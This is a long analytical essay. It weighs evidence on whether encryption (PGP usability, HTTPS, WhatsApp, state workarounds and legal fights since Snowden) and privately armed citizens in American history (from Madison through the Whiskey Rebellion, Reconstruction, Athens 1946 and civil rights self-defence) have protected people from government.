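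*The Privacy Paradox* (Rider, 2016) reviews 112 congressional hearings and statements on encryption from 1993 to 1999 to see how politicians and witnesses talked about privacy. The dominant argument for looser controls was that encryption would protect buyers and sellers from criminals. Speakers also distrusted the government and preferred to let markets prevent crime. Lawmakers withdrew their proposals, and Rider concludes that they spent the next decade working quietly with companies so that police could still carry out surveillance. The hearings are good evidence of how people argued in public, but they can't establish what happened after 1999. For the later period, Whittaker uses the documents that Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked in 2013.

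"Trade" is a slightly misleading word here. The administration let companies do as they liked with personal data two years before it lifted the controls on encryption, and it could have done one without the other. If the controls had stayed, people would still have had the advertising and data collection, and weaker encryption as well. Whittaker is more persuasive when she says that activists worried so much about the government that they paid too little attention to companies.

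States also obtained private messages through companies long before the internet. Myers West (2018), in *Cryptographic imaginaries and the networked public*, writes that the US Senate's Church Committee uncovered in the 1970s a thirty-year NSA programme to obtain copies of telegrams leaving the country, which the telegraph companies handed over. Internet companies have far more to hand over, including records of what people read, buy and search for.

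### Why few people used PGP

PGP was free and strong, and after 2000 it was clearly legal, yet hardly anyone used it. Myers West blames patents and the law in her part of Gehl, Karppi and colleagues' *If Not, Else* (2023). RSA Data Security sold encryption to software companies and enforced its patents aggressively. PGP's code was complicated and its author was under criminal investigation, so companies that wanted encryption in their products had good reasons to buy it from RSA instead. RSA designed its products for businesses, so engineers built encryption into the internet for online shops but not for private messages.

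This explains why companies avoided PGP in the 1990s, but not why so few individuals used it, since they could download it for free. "Why Johnny Can't Encrypt", a 1999 paper by Alma Whitten and J. D. Tygar that BuzzFeed News calls a seminal work on usable security, offers a better explanation. Whitten and Tygar recruited twelve experienced email users aged 20 to 49, all with at least some college education. None could explain the difference between public and private key cryptography beforehand.

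Each participant played the coordinator of a political campaign and had to email the candidate's secret itinerary to five colleagues using PGP 5.0. They had to encrypt the message and sign it to prove who sent it. They had 90 minutes and the manuals. The researchers played the colleagues and replied to mistakes by complaining that the message was unreadable or that the secret had gone out in plain text.

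Only four of the twelve participants signed and encrypted the message correctly. Three accidentally sent the secret unencrypted, and one of them seemed to believe that PGP had encrypted it for him. Seven encrypted it with their own public keys, so only the sender could decrypt it. Two of the seven corrected the mistake after fairly explicit hints. Another participant created a new pair of keys for each colleague and never worked out what was wrong. One participant who received an encrypted reply tried for 25 minutes to decrypt it but failed.

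Twelve beginners in a single session is a small sample, but later tests had similar results. In 2015 researchers asked pairs of people to write to each other with Mailvelope, a browser add-on that brings PGP to webmail. Nine of the ten pairs failed, and BuzzFeed News reports that only one of the nine managed to exchange public keys. One participant said that in real life he would have given up after five minutes and phoned instead.

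*27 Years and 81 Million Opportunities Later* (Stransky, Wiese and colleagues, 2022) found the same thing on a much larger scale in the email records of an entire university. Only 5.46 percent of users had ever used PGP or S/MIME, a rival standard common in large organisations, and they were six times more likely to use S/MIME than PGP. Users encrypted 0.06 percent of all messages, or roughly 49,000 out of 81 million. Even pairs of users who had set up S/MIME and exchanged the necessary certificates encrypted an average of only 3.36 percent of their messages to each other.

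The RSA patent expired in September 2000, a few months after the export rules changed. PGP use remained tiny over the next two decades, which suggests that patents and legal doubts had not been the main obstacle. Reuter, Boudaoud and colleagues (2021) found in *Secure Email* that more than 60 percent of email users were unaware of email encryption tools and had never tried one, although about the same share considered encrypted email important. The survey *SoK* (2018) lists PGP's creator, Phil Zimmermann, among the experts who were abandoning it.

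Zimmermann had wanted encryption to be routine, but so few people used it that sending an encrypted email marked a person as unusual, even if nobody could read the message.

### Encryption by default after 2013

Snowden's disclosures embarrassed the companies that had supplied data to the NSA. Whittaker says they tried to regain trust by encrypting more of their traffic and adding strong encryption to iPhones and Android phones. Because users didn't have to do anything, these measures worked on a scale that PGP never reached.

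HTTPS, the encrypted version of the system browsers use to fetch web pages, is the clearest example. A government monitoring the connection can usually tell that someone visited Wikipedia, but not which article they read. To use HTTPS, a website needs a certificate, a file in which a trusted organisation vouches for the site's public key. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit, began giving certificates away and automated the process of issuing them. By its own figures, relayed in Willison (2025), it issued its millionth certificate in March 2016, was issuing a million a day by September 2018, and often issued ten million a day in late 2025. The share of Firefox traffic protected by HTTPS rose from 39 percent at the start of 2016 to about 80 percent in December 2025. Free certificates probably contributed at least as much to that rise as Snowden's disclosures did.

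The percentage is even higher for Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites. TechnologyChecker's *HTTPS Usage Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) reports that 98.86 percent of requests through Cloudflare's network between July and September 2026 used HTTPS, although September's data were provisional. Cloudflare counts requests while Firefox counts page loads, and their users differ, so the two percentages don't show that HTTPS use jumped between 2025 and 2026.

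Browser makers have also started to turn on encryption by default. Mozilla's *HTTPS First in Firefox 136* (2025) describes a change that makes the browser try HTTPS first for everyone and fall back to an unencrypted connection if the site doesn't support it. An earlier, stricter mode was unsuitable as a default because it showed error pages. The new setting raised HTTPS requests by at least 1.5 percent without any new error pages, so almost none of the people it protected will have noticed.

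WhatsApp brought the same approach to private messages. In April 2016 it finished turning on end-to-end encryption for all its users, using a method designed by Signal's developers. By 2018, according to *SoK*, WhatsApp had over a billion users, while Signal had millions. WhatsApp users never see a key because their phones create the keys automatically and the company's server passes the public ones to other people's phones.

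This convenience requires Bob to trust the server. His phone relies on it to supply Alice's real key, and a dishonest server could supply one belonging to the police. Users can rule this out by comparing security codes, but that brings back some of the work that people found so hard in PGP. In 2018 two officials from GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA, suggested a related method, in which a provider would silently add an investigator to a conversation. The encryption would remain intact, but the investigator would also have a key.

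HTTPS does even less to stop a government from obtaining data that a company already holds. It protects a search query only on its way to Google, which decrypts and stores it. Nearly all web traffic is now protected from cable taps, but the companies that receive it hold more information about their users than any cable tap in the 1990s could have revealed.

### Ways around a strong cipher

No attacker can break a 128-bit key by guessing it, but intelligence agencies and police forces usually look for an easier way to get the data.

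Governments often don't need to read a message, because metadata, the record of who communicated with whom, when and from where, can tell them enough. If a newspaper prints a leaked document on Tuesday, and phone records show that only one official with access to it called the reporter on Monday night, the ministry can identify the likely source without knowing what the two discussed. End-to-end encryption leaves most of these records in place unless a service takes care not to keep them. Signal keeps very little. When a federal grand jury demanded a user's records from its developers in 2016, they could supply only the dates the account was created and last connected.

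Police can also ask a company for whatever it has stored unencrypted, such as emails, photos, search histories and phone backups. This is the cheapest method for a government that has legal power over the company, and it can cover very large numbers of people. Whittaker's argument centres on this method.

If a messaging company can't read its users' messages, an investigator can attack the phone instead. Pegasus, spyware that the Israeli company NSO Group sells to governments, takes control of a phone and reads messages after the phone has decrypted them. In 2019, WhatsApp accused NSO of using its service to target about 1,400 devices, including those of journalists and human rights activists. The attacks did not break WhatsApp's encryption. In 2016, the FBI asked a court to make Apple write software to get into the phone of a dead gunman in San Bernardino, California. Apple refused, and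 the FBI paid someone else to break into the phone.

In 2020 European police took over EncroChat, a service that sold encrypted phones, many of them to criminals. French investigators used its servers to send the phones software that copied messages before they were encrypted. They read the conversations for weeks, and police across Europe made thousands of arrests. A small service whose customers have something to hide is a tempting target because one successful intrusion exposes every customer.

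Agencies can also weaken encryption before anyone uses it. According to Whittaker, the NSA began a programme codenamed BULLRUN in 2000 to get data through relationships with technology companies and, where it could not, to undermine encryption. GCHQ had a similar programme called EDGEHILL. Whittaker also repeats the allegation that the NSA paid RSA $10 million to put a vulnerability into its security software. RSA has denied knowingly weakening its products.

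Myers West gives a related example, in which the NSA compromised a random number generator in a US government standard. Encryption keys have to be random, because an attacker who can predict them doesn't have to try every possibility. Suppose a faulty generator could produce only 2³², or about 4.3 billion, different 128-bit keys. An attacker making a trillion guesses a second would find the right one in under a hundredth of a second, instead of the 10¹⁹ years needed to search all 128-bit keys. The government standard had a subtler flaw. Whoever chose the generator's constants could keep a secret number and use it to predict later output from a small sample of earlier output, while the numbers looked random to everyone else.

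A government can collect metadata and company records on a whole population, but hacking phones takes time, money and undisclosed software flaws, which the manufacturer may fix once it finds out about them. Default encryption therefore pushes agencies away from reading everybody's messages and toward choosing whom to investigate, or, in Zimmermann's terms, from fishing with a driftnet to fishing with a hook. This limits mass surveillance but does little to protect a dissident the government has already targeted.

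### Snowden and Burgess

Snowden's leak is the best-documented case of encryption keeping a secret from a powerful state. He used encrypted tools to contact the journalist Glenn Greenwald and the filmmaker Laura Poitras. The NSA had one of the largest interception systems ever built, but Myers West writes that the tools hid their communications from the agency long enough for Snowden to reach Hong Kong and for the first articles to appear.

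Snowden's disclosures also nearly didn't happen. When he first wrote to Greenwald anonymously and asked him to install PGP, Greenwald put it off for weeks because it was too much trouble, so Snowden approached Poitras, who already knew how to use it. Even a technical expert who knew what the NSA could do had trouble finding a reporter who could read his encrypted email.

The leak had some effect. In 2015 Congress ended the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records, one of the programmes Snowden had exposed. Encryption helped him get the story out, which is probably the strongest evidence for the protection claim. But the reform also depended on newspapers that were free to print the story and a legislature that could vote against an intelligence agency. Under a tyranny, a reporter might have received the same encrypted messages but had nowhere to publish the story.

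Jessica Burgess, a Nebraska mother who helped her daughter obtain an abortion in early 2022, had no such protection. Meta gave the police their Facebook Messenger conversations, which Whittaker says were key evidence in the convictions of both women. Burgess went to prison for two years.

Whittaker presents the case as a consequence of *Dobbs*, the June 2022 Supreme Court decision that ended the constitutional right to abortion. But the events she describes happened before the decision, so the state can't have convicted Burgess under a law it passed in response. This weakens the case as an example of how quickly governments can apply new laws to old data. It doesn't affect Whittaker's argument about the messages, which Meta could read and therefore had to hand over when the law required it.

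Messenger offered end-to-end encryption in 2022, but users had to switch it on for each conversation. Meta made it the default in December 2023. If it had done so two years earlier, it would have had no readable copy to give the police, though officers might still have found the conversation on one of the phones.

### Dissidents under authoritarian governments

Snowden and Burgess both lived under a government with independent courts, but having encryption may be dangerous where a ruler can jail people for using it. Ethiopia arrested the Zone 9 bloggers, who wrote about politics and human rights abuses, and the charges included using encryption tools to protect their correspondence. Prosecutors didn't need to decrypt anything, because they treated the use of encryption as evidence of a crime. Myers West also lists China, Egypt, Pakistan, Senegal, India and Britain as countries that tightly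 control encryption, criminalise some uses of it or let the authorities compel people to decrypt.

A government that permits encryption may still treat its use as suspicious. Myers West notes that American intelligence agencies paid closer attention to people who used Tor, a browser that hides what its users visit. WhatsApp users face much less of this risk because an agency can't put a billion people on a watch list, so a dissident gains more from an app that everybody has than from a stronger one that only dissidents have.

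But a government with enough power over companies can decide which app everybody has. China blocks WhatsApp and Signal, and most people there use WeChat, whose owner, Tencent, can read their messages. Chinese users often avoid the censors with wordplay instead of ciphers. Myers West describes how they mocked President Hu Jintao's talk of a harmonious society by writing "river crab", which sounds like the Chinese word for "harmonious", and said that a censored post had been "river-crabbed". A joke like that needs no special software and can spread in public, but it is useless for planning a secret meeting.

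Attackers on a network can sometimes remove encryption without the users noticing. Email servers usually encrypt the connection between them only if both agree to, and an attacker between them can delete the offer to encrypt, so that each server treats the other as unable to do so. VICE's *Email Encryption Is Broken* reports a study in which more than 95 percent of messages from Tunisia to Gmail arrived with this encryption removed. In seven countries, network attacks left more than 20 percent of messages to Gmail unencrypted. These figures suggest that encryption gives little protection against whoever controls the network if it can be turned off unnoticed, but they don't show who was responsible or whether anyone read the mail.

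It is hard to tell from cases like these whether encrypted messaging makes dissidents safer overall. The arrests in Ethiopia show that encryption can attract punishment, but not how many people it has kept out of prison, because news reports cover arrests and miss the meetings that police never heard about. Activists in the most danger are also the most likely to install Signal, so a simple comparison might find more arrests among its users even if it protected them well. A fair test would compare people with and without encrypted messaging who faced similar risks under the same government.

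### The legal fights since Snowden

Governments have continued to fight default encryption, which suggests that it deprives them of something. The FBI's concern, which it calls "going dark", is that investigators with a valid court order may find nothing they can read. According to Rider, participants in this debate take the market arguments of the 1990s for granted and argue mostly about court orders. Whittaker thinks some officials want to recover the easier access they had before Snowden. Both explanations could be true, since police investigating a murder and officials who miss mass surveillance would object to the same encryption.

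Many of the recent proposals concern children. In February 2024 Nevada's attorney general asked a court to stop Meta from offering end-to-end encryption to minors on Messenger, two months after Meta made it the default. The court refused to issue an immediate order, but the case continued. Whittaker also objects to Britain's Online Safety Bill, Australia's industry codes and a European Union proposal to detect images of child abuse in private messages. In November 2025 the EU's member governments agreed on a version of the EU proposal that would not force companies to scan messages, and took it into negotiations with the European Parliament.

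Britain has gone furthest in pressing a single company. In early 2025 it secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted backups in iCloud, Apple's storage service. Apple withdrew its strongest backup encryption from customers in Britain rather than build a way in. In August the US director of national intelligence said Britain had dropped the demand, but in October newspapers reported a new order, limited to British users.

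Whittaker had warned that nobody can weaken a network in one place without weakening it everywhere, and that a British law could therefore endanger the Belarusian government-in-exile. She would probably have been right if Apple had built a secret way into its backups. Instead, Apple turned off end-to-end encryption for backups in Britain and kept it available elsewhere. Governments can therefore also undermine encryption one market at a time. British customers lost the protection because a single company controlled it, without anyone having to ban the mathematics or remove a program from the internet.

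### If key escrow had won

Whittaker gives the best reply to her own criticism of the 1990s. She imagines that the activists had lost and everyone had to accept a government-approved system with a back door, something like the Clipper chip. Outside experts could not have examined such a system properly, and she thinks encrypted commerce could not have grown. She still considers the 1999 outcome a victory, though a narrow one.

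Winning the freedom to use encryption mattered most after 2013, when public anger gave companies a reason to use it. Apple and WhatsApp could then design products that they themselves could not unlock. Under compulsory key escrow, the government could have demanded the keys whatever the companies promised their customers. Signal's developers would have had to break the law to publish the method that WhatsApp later adopted.

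It is less certain that key escrow would have lasted. Blaze expected it to fail anyway, and even a compulsory system might have collapsed after a few thefts of keys, or survived only in the United States. But products and standards can take a long time to recover from bad rules. The weak encryption settings created for export still endangered browsers in 2015. Even without escrow, it took 16 years from the end of the export controls for WhatsApp to give a billion people encryption they could use without understanding it.

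## Armed citizens in American history

The American case for an armed population as a check on government relies heavily on a calculation James Madison made in 1788. He was defending the proposed Constitution, whose opponents feared that the new federal government would build an army and use it to crush the states.

### Madison's arithmetic

In *The Federalist 46*, Madison calls this fear absurd but assumes for the sake of argument that it comes true. He estimates that no country can keep a standing army larger than one hundredth of its population, or one twenty-fifth of the people able to bear arms. For the United States, that meant at most 25,000 or 30,000 soldiers. They would face a militia of nearly half a million armed citizens, who would outnumber them by at least 16 to one.

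Madison's figures imply a population of 2.5 to 3 million. The first census, in 1790, counted 3.9 million, including nearly 700,000 enslaved people, who had no place in his militia. Horwitz and Anderson (2009), in *Guns, Democracy, and the Insurrectionist Idea*, write that the states needed militias partly to help slave owners control enslaved people. Madison also counts men without comparing their weapons, which made sense when a soldier's musket was little better than a farmer's.

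Madison's calculation depends on the state governments as well as on numbers. His militiamen are "united and conducted by governments possessing their affections and confidence". Those governments appoint the officers, write to one another and agree on a plan. Before any fighting, citizens refuse to cooperate with federal officers, governors show their disapproval, and legislatures create legal obstacles. Madison thinks the federal government would be unwilling to face several neighbouring states doing this together.

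Horwitz, who led a gun-control group, and Anderson complain that gun-rights writers quote Madison on the half million citizens but leave out the governments. They are mostly right, but one passage in the essay favours their opponents, because in it Madison treats private arms as having some value by themselves. He says that European kings are afraid to trust their people with arms, and that with arms alone the people might be able to throw off their rulers. He is much more confident that every tyranny in Europe would soon fall if the people also had local governments of their own choosing and loyal officers.

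Madison also expected that voters would never allow a large army in peacetime. Constituting America's *Federalist No. 46* says he was right for about a century and a half, since the country quickly shrank its army after the Civil War and the First World War. Today the United States has about 1.3 million people on active duty. The National Guard, which descends from the state militias that Madison expected to outnumber the army many times over, has roughly 430,000, about a third as many. It depends on federal money and equipment, and the president can take command of it.

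### Deterrence, resistance and revolution

Private weapons might check a government through deterrence, resistance or revolution. In deterrence, rulers give up a plan because they expect people to shoot. In resistance, armed people block a particular act or protect themselves from an attacker, while the government stays in place. In a revolution, armed people replace the government.

Madison relies mainly on deterrence. He asks what degree of madness could drive the federal government to attack the states, and he describes the fighting only to show why it would not happen.

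Deterrence is the hardest of the three to test, because if it works, nothing happens. A historian can't easily tell a government that feared its armed citizens from one that had no wish to oppress them. Failures are easier to find. An armed public can deter only what enough of its armed members are willing to fight over. In 1942 the federal government forced about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them American citizens, into camps. Millions of other Americans owned guns, but few of them objected and none took up arms to stop it.

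*Is there a Relationship between Guns and Freedom?* (2008), by the prominent gun-rights scholar David Kopel with Moody and Nemerov, lists several wars in which privately owned arms helped to replace a regime with a freer one, including the American, Greek and Irish wars of independence. The American example is fair, since colonists did bring their own muskets, but they also had elected assemblies, a regular army and a foreign ally. At Yorktown in 1781, the last major battle of the war, France supplied the fleet that cut off the British escape and about half of the soldiers on the American side.

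Most of the argument in the United States is about a narrower claim, the insurrectionist reading of the Second Amendment, which holds that individuals have a right to own guns so that they can stop their government from becoming tyrannical. Dorf on Law's *No, There Is No Nuanced Version of the Second Amendment Insurrectionist View* (2022) describes this reading as having gone from a fringe joke to a sacred precept.

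Horwitz and Anderson reject this reading, using a distinction from the historian Garry Wills. A people may overthrow a government it considers unjust, but it cannot sensibly claim that the government's own constitution permits this. They accept a natural right of revolution if, for example, a government abolished elections and closed the courts. But they deny that anyone has a right to shoot at officials of an elected government over a law he finds tyrannical, because he would be overruling every other voter.

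That answers who has the right to rebel, but not whether armed citizens have protected anyone. Horwitz and Anderson's history is more useful for the second question than their constitutional argument is.

### The Whiskey Rebellion

Farmers in western Pennsylvania were the first to test the new government. They could not haul raw grain over the mountains to market, so they distilled it into whiskey, which Congress had taxed in 1791. The tax hurt them, and distillers who did not comply faced trial in Philadelphia, hundreds of miles away.

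On 16 July 1794 about 500 local militiamen marched to the home of General John Neville, who supervised the tax in the area, and tried to make him resign. Neville and a few soldiers fought back. Two militiamen died, Neville escaped, and the attackers looted and burned his house. Two weeks later 6,000 men gathered outside Pittsburgh in a show of force, and some said they were repeating the Revolution.

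The rebels had weapons, officers and a grievance that many of their neighbours shared, but no state government supported them. President Washington offered them an amnesty, and when they would not submit, he sent well over 10,000 militiamen from eastern Pennsylvania and neighbouring states across the mountains. The rebel leaders fled before the troops arrived. Courts convicted two men, and Washington pardoned both.

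Madison calculated that the militia would protect the people from the federal army, but in 1794 the militia was the federal army, and it marched for the government because most Americans thought the government was in the right. Even politicians who hated the tax agreed. William Findley, a congressman from western Pennsylvania, had campaigned against the tax but thought it a great error to believe that people could violently oppose one law and still respect the government.

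The rebels had some success, since threats and mass refusal to pay made the tax very hard to collect in the west for three years. But the tax survived the rebellion and ended only in 1802, after voters had put Thomas Jefferson's party in power.

The Alien and Sedition Acts of 1798 were a better candidate for federal tyranny. Among other things, they made it a crime to publish malicious criticism of the government. Jefferson and Madison secretly drafted resolutions of protest for the legislatures of Kentucky and Virginia, and two years later the voters removed President Adams. This was roughly how Madison had said the states would respond, and it stopped well short of the armed stage. Jefferson was no friendlier to rebels as president. According to Horwitz and Anderson, he used the regular army in New York and Vermont to enforce his ban on trade with Europe.

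### The states go to war

Madison's full scenario came true in 1861. With the support of most of their white citizens, Southern state governments consulted one another, agreed on a common plan and raised armies of citizens under officers they trusted. They then fought the federal government for four years.

The Southern states seceded to protect slavery. The federal government, which Madison had described as the possible tyrant, freed four million people whom the state governments and their militias had helped keep in bondage. President Lincoln argued that the states had no legal right to secede and that a minority could not break up a republic whenever it lost an election.

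The Civil War supports Madison's view that local governments make armed citizens much more formidable, since the Confederacy lasted far longer than the whiskey rebels. But the war doesn't support the assumption that armed citizens led by local governments will side with liberty.

### Freed people and white paramilitaries

After the Civil War, during Reconstruction, the federal government tried to rebuild the South and secure the rights of former slaves. Both sides of the American gun debate cite this period as evidence for their position.

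Southern legislatures began by trying to disarm freed people. An 1865 Mississippi law, for example, forbade them to keep or carry firearms without a licence from county officials. The legal scholars Robert Cottrol and Raymond Diamond argue that such laws aimed to leave Black southerners defenceless, and that Black people who had guns and acted together often defended themselves successfully. Horwitz and Anderson agree that the laws were a disgrace and that freed people should have had the same right to arms as whites, but they think the laws had little to do with the outcome. In their view, the Ku Klux Klan, the Knights of the White Camellia and the local rifle clubs, which acted as the armed wing of the Democratic Party, were far more destructive. These groups disarmed, beat and murdered Black people whether or not a statute allowed it.

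The oppressors in this case were therefore private citizens with guns, helped by local officials who refused to prosecute them. At Camilla, Georgia, in 1868, a lightly armed group of freedmen walked into town behind a band to hear a Republican candidate speak. White townsmen organised in rifle squads opened fire and chased the freedmen into the countryside. They killed nine over several days, and only two Republicans voted in Camilla that autumn.

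In Wilmington, North Carolina, however, Black residents patrolled the streets at night with guns and fence rails that same year, and after four nights the Klan was finished in the city. Black residents voted freely that autumn. Horwitz and Anderson take this case from the historian Steven Hahn, who found many others in which freed people organised, armed themselves and won for a while. The weapons surely contributed to the success in Wilmington.

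The federal government then broke the Klan across much of the South. Congress passed the Ku Klux Klan Act in 1871, prosecutors charged hundreds of Klansmen, and the army went into South Carolina to root them out. The historian Eric Foner points out that the courts convicted only a small fraction of the guilty. Violence still fell sharply, and the elections of 1872 were the most peaceful of Reconstruction. Black members of the state militias contributed to this, but no local force had achieved anything on the scale of the federal campaign.

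### The Colfax massacre

Louisiana's 1872 election left two sets of officials claiming the same offices. In the town of Colfax, Black men occupied the courthouse to defend the Republican claimants. They dug trenches, drilled, and held the building for about three weeks.

On 13 April 1873, white attackers assaulted the Black men defending the courthouse in Colfax, Louisiana. The attackers had gathered volunteers from as far as 100 miles away, according to the Louisiana history magazine 64 Parishes. *How Many Died in the Colfax Massacre?* (Lane 2026), written with the historian David Ballantyne, puts the attacking force at about 140 heavily armed men under former Confederate officers, and the defending force at roughly the same number. The attackers had a small cannon. They drove most of the defenders into the courthouse and set it on fire. Most of the Black men who died were trying to flee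 or had already surrendered.

The defenders lost despite equal numbers because the other side had artillery, experienced officers and a much larger population to recruit from. Help also came too late. William Ward, a Black Union veteran who commanded the local militia company, had left for New Orleans two days earlier to ask the governor for armed support. Two deputy marshals reached Colfax on 15 April and found bodies lying around the courthouse. The US Army arrived about two weeks later.

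Horwitz and Anderson write that the attackers killed hundreds, which is too high. Lane and Ballantyne checked the records and put the number between 62 and 80. The lower figure comes from the marshals' report, which accounted for 60 bodies and two men too badly wounded to survive, and the upper figure comes from a list of names that an army lieutenant compiled in 1875. Lane and Ballantyne trace some of the exaggeration to the killers and their admirers, who thought a higher count made the victory more glorious. Legal News' *Colfax riot or massacre* quotes a marker that state officials put up in the mid-twentieth century and that stood until 2021. It gave the Black death toll as 150 and said the event "marked the end of carpetbag misrule in the South" (carpetbaggers were northerners who had come south after the war). Its writers evidently regarded the attackers as citizens who had thrown off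 a bad government.

Federal authorities arrested nine of the attackers and convicted three. In 1876 the Supreme Court overturned the convictions in *United States v. Cruikshank*, which made it much harder for the federal government to prosecute such private violence.

### Who overthrew the Reconstruction governments

The best American examples of armed citizens defeating a government come from the years after Colfax. In September 1874 about 5,000 members of the White League, most of them Confederate veterans, attacked the Louisiana state government in New Orleans. James Longstreet, a former Confederate general, commanded the roughly 3,500 Black and white police and militiamen who defended it. The White League won and held the state's buildings for three days, withdrawing only when the stronger federal government sent troops. By any neutral definition, this was a successful revolution against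 a state government.

The same thing happened on a smaller scale that winter in Vicksburg, Mississippi. White men forced the county's Black sheriff, Peter Crosby, out of office. He returned with several hundred armed supporters and the governor's backing, and a white force shot them down. The attackers went on killing Black residents for ten days, leaving at least 29 dead, until federal troops arrived and put Crosby back in office.

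The government then stopped sending troops, and President Grant sent none to Mississippi during the violent election campaign of 1875. He later said that northern Republicans had warned him the party might lose Ohio if he intervened. White paramilitaries suppressed the Republican vote in daylight and without masks, and Democrats took the legislature.

South Carolina is the strongest counterexample to the idea that more guns would have saved Reconstruction. Hahn estimates that as many as 100,000 Black men served in its militia. They had units, officers and for years a friendly state government, which is nearly everything Madison asked for. At Hamburg in 1876, white rifle clubs attacked a militia company after a quarrel over the right of way, captured about 30 men and executed five of them. One of the white paramilitaries announced that "the Constitution is played out". Republicans lost the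 state that autumn to violence and election fraud. Foner gives two military reasons for defeats like these: Black southerners tended to have worse weapons, and nearly every white man in the region had been trained to fight.

Horwitz and Anderson conclude that freed people needed a strong federal government, and that private force was the main danger to them. The evidence on outcomes supports them. Black men voted and held office where federal power was present, and even brave and well-organised Black militias lost where it had left. But a strong government was not enough. Grant had an army in 1875 and chose not to send it, and before the war the same federal government had used its marshals to return escaped slaves to their owners. People whom the government has decided to abandon may have only their own weapons and neighbours, and in Wilmington those were enough to get them through an election.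 Cottrol and Diamond have a good case that disarming them made things worse, which is a weaker claim than saying that arms would have won.

### The Battle of Athens, 1946

Gun-rights writers' favorite rebellion took place in McMinn County, Tennessee. The best-known account is Lones Seiber's "The Battle of Athens" (*American Heritage*, 1985). A political boss named Paul Cantrell had run the county since 1936. The sheriff and his deputies earned a fee for each person they jailed, so they arrested people freely. They kept power by controlling the vote count. Residents complained to the US Department of Justice about fraud in several elections, without result.

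About 3,000 men from the county came home from the Second World War, and a group of them ran their own candidates in the August 1946 election. The sheriff brought in about 200 armed deputies for election day. One deputy shot Tom Gillespie, an elderly Black farmer who was trying to vote. Gillespie survived. As the polls closed, deputies carried ballot boxes to the county jail in Athens, where they could count the votes in private.

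The veterans broke into an armoury, took rifles and ammunition, and surrounded the jail. They shot at it for several hours and then threw dynamite. The deputies surrendered in the early morning. Nobody had died, though a crowd beat some of the deputies and wrecked their cars. The veterans' candidates won the count and took office.

Armed resistance succeeded in Athens. The oppressors were a small group of local officials, and the veterans had already tried voting and appealing to the federal government. Without weapons, they would probably have lost another stolen election. They used force only to get the votes counted, unlike the whiskey rebels, who wanted to block a law that an elected Congress had passed.

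Private gun ownership explains less of the veterans' victory than the story's admirers suppose. Many of the rifles belonged to the government, and the army had taught the men to use them. The veterans also needed the state to stay out of the fight. The governor did not send in the Tennessee State Guard, and nobody tried to restore the deputies afterwards. If he had sided with Cantrell, the veterans would have faced a stronger government force, as the whiskey rebels did in 1794. The new officials ended the fee system, but within months some of the movement's leaders were publicly complaining that one political machine had replaced another.

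### Armed protection in the civil rights movement

Many people in the civil rights movement kept guns, although the movement is famous for nonviolence. Armed friends guarded Martin Luther King's house in Montgomery after a bombing in 1956. Kopel and colleagues mention that Eleanor Roosevelt carried a handgun on her civil rights travels in the South, and that Condoleezza Rice's father joined an armed neighbourhood patrol. They write that civil rights workers could protect themselves from the Klan because so many of the workers were armed.

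Three historians have made the case in detail. Charles Cobb worked in Mississippi for the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC), one of the movement's main organisations. In *This Nonviolent Stuff'll Get You Killed* (2014), he argues that organisers survived in the countryside partly because the families who housed them would shoot back. The title comes from a remark that Hartman Turnbow, a Mississippi farmer, made to King. Soon after Turnbow tried to register to vote in 1963, night riders firebombed his home, and he came out with a rifle and drove them off. The sheriff then arrested him on suspicion of burning his own house.

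Turnbow's rifle probably saved his family that night, but it was no use against the sheriff, and he still needed lawyers and the Justice Department to clear him. Guns at home also did not help people whom attackers caught by surprise. Medgar Evers, who led the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People in Mississippi, owned several guns, but a sniper shot him in his driveway in June 1963. A year later a deputy sheriff in Neshoba County jailed three civil rights workers and released them into a Klan ambush.

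Lance Hill's *The Deacons for Defense* (2004) describes the best-known armed group. Black men in Jonesboro, Louisiana, many of them veterans, formed the Deacons in 1964 to protect volunteers from the Congress of Racial Equality (CORE). They guarded houses, escorted cars at night and kept in touch by radio. One of the few cases of deterrence that witnesses could observe came in March 1965, when the police brought a fire engine to turn its hose on students picketing a school. Several Deacons arrived and loaded their shotguns in full view, and the police withdrew.

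The Deacons' second chapter, in the paper-mill town of Bogalusa, faced one of the strongest Klan groups in the country and a police force that did little to stop it. In July 1965 a white crowd attacked a march there, and a Deacon named Henry Austin shot one of the attackers, who survived. Within weeks the Justice Department sued the local Klan, and in December a federal court ordered the Klan to stop terrorising Black residents. Hill argues that the Deacons forced the federal government to act, because officials feared open war between armed Black men and the Klan more than offending white southerners.

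The sequence of events fits Hill's argument, but the federal government was also under other pressure. CORE had been organising marches in Bogalusa for months, with reporters covering them. The police attack on marchers at Selma in March had shocked the country, and Congress was about to pass the Voting Rights Act. It's hard to say how quickly the Justice Department would have acted without the shooting. Even on his account, the Deacons' role was to make the situation dangerous enough that the federal government stepped in and defeated the Klan with lawsuits.

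Akinyele Umoja gives local organisation more of the credit. In *We Will Shoot Back* (2013), he describes how someone planted a bomb in the car of George Metcalfe, a Black community leader in Natchez, Mississippi, in August 1965. Black residents formed an armed group to protect their neighbourhoods and meetings while others boycotted white-owned shops. In December the city gave in to many of their demands, including hiring more Black police officers. The boycott cost the merchants money, and the guns made it harder for the Klan to end it by terror. Umoja also records that some enforcers threatened or punished Black shoppers who ignored the boycott, so a protective group could also use force on its own community.

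These groups mostly defended themselves against private attackers while federal law was moving in their favour. They did not try to overthrow the state governments of Mississippi or Louisiana. The end of legal segregation in schools shows how much depended on the federal government. In 1957 the governor of Arkansas used the state's National Guard to keep nine Black students out of a school in Little Rock. This was again Madison's militia under a popular state government, resisting federal power. President Eisenhower took command of the Guard and sent in the army, and the same guardsmen who had kept the students out helped to protect them. Even so, Constituting America gives soldiers only a small part in ending segregation. It says formal resistance ended after the Civil Rights Act of 1964 allowed the government to cut off school funding to segregated districts.

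### Guns inside the legislature

Armed groups that confronted the government directly did worse than the Deacons. In 1966 Huey Newton and Bobby Seale founded the Black Panther Party in Oakland, California, and its members began following police patrols with loaded guns, which was legal at the time. When the state legislature took up a bill to ban the practice, armed Panthers walked into the state capitol in protest in May 1967. Governor Ronald Reagan signed the ban that summer. In December 1969 Chicago police raided the apartment of Fred Hampton, a Panther leader, and shot him dead in his bed. The Panthers' guns brought them attention and recruits, but also gave officials a reason to tighten the law and a justification for raids.

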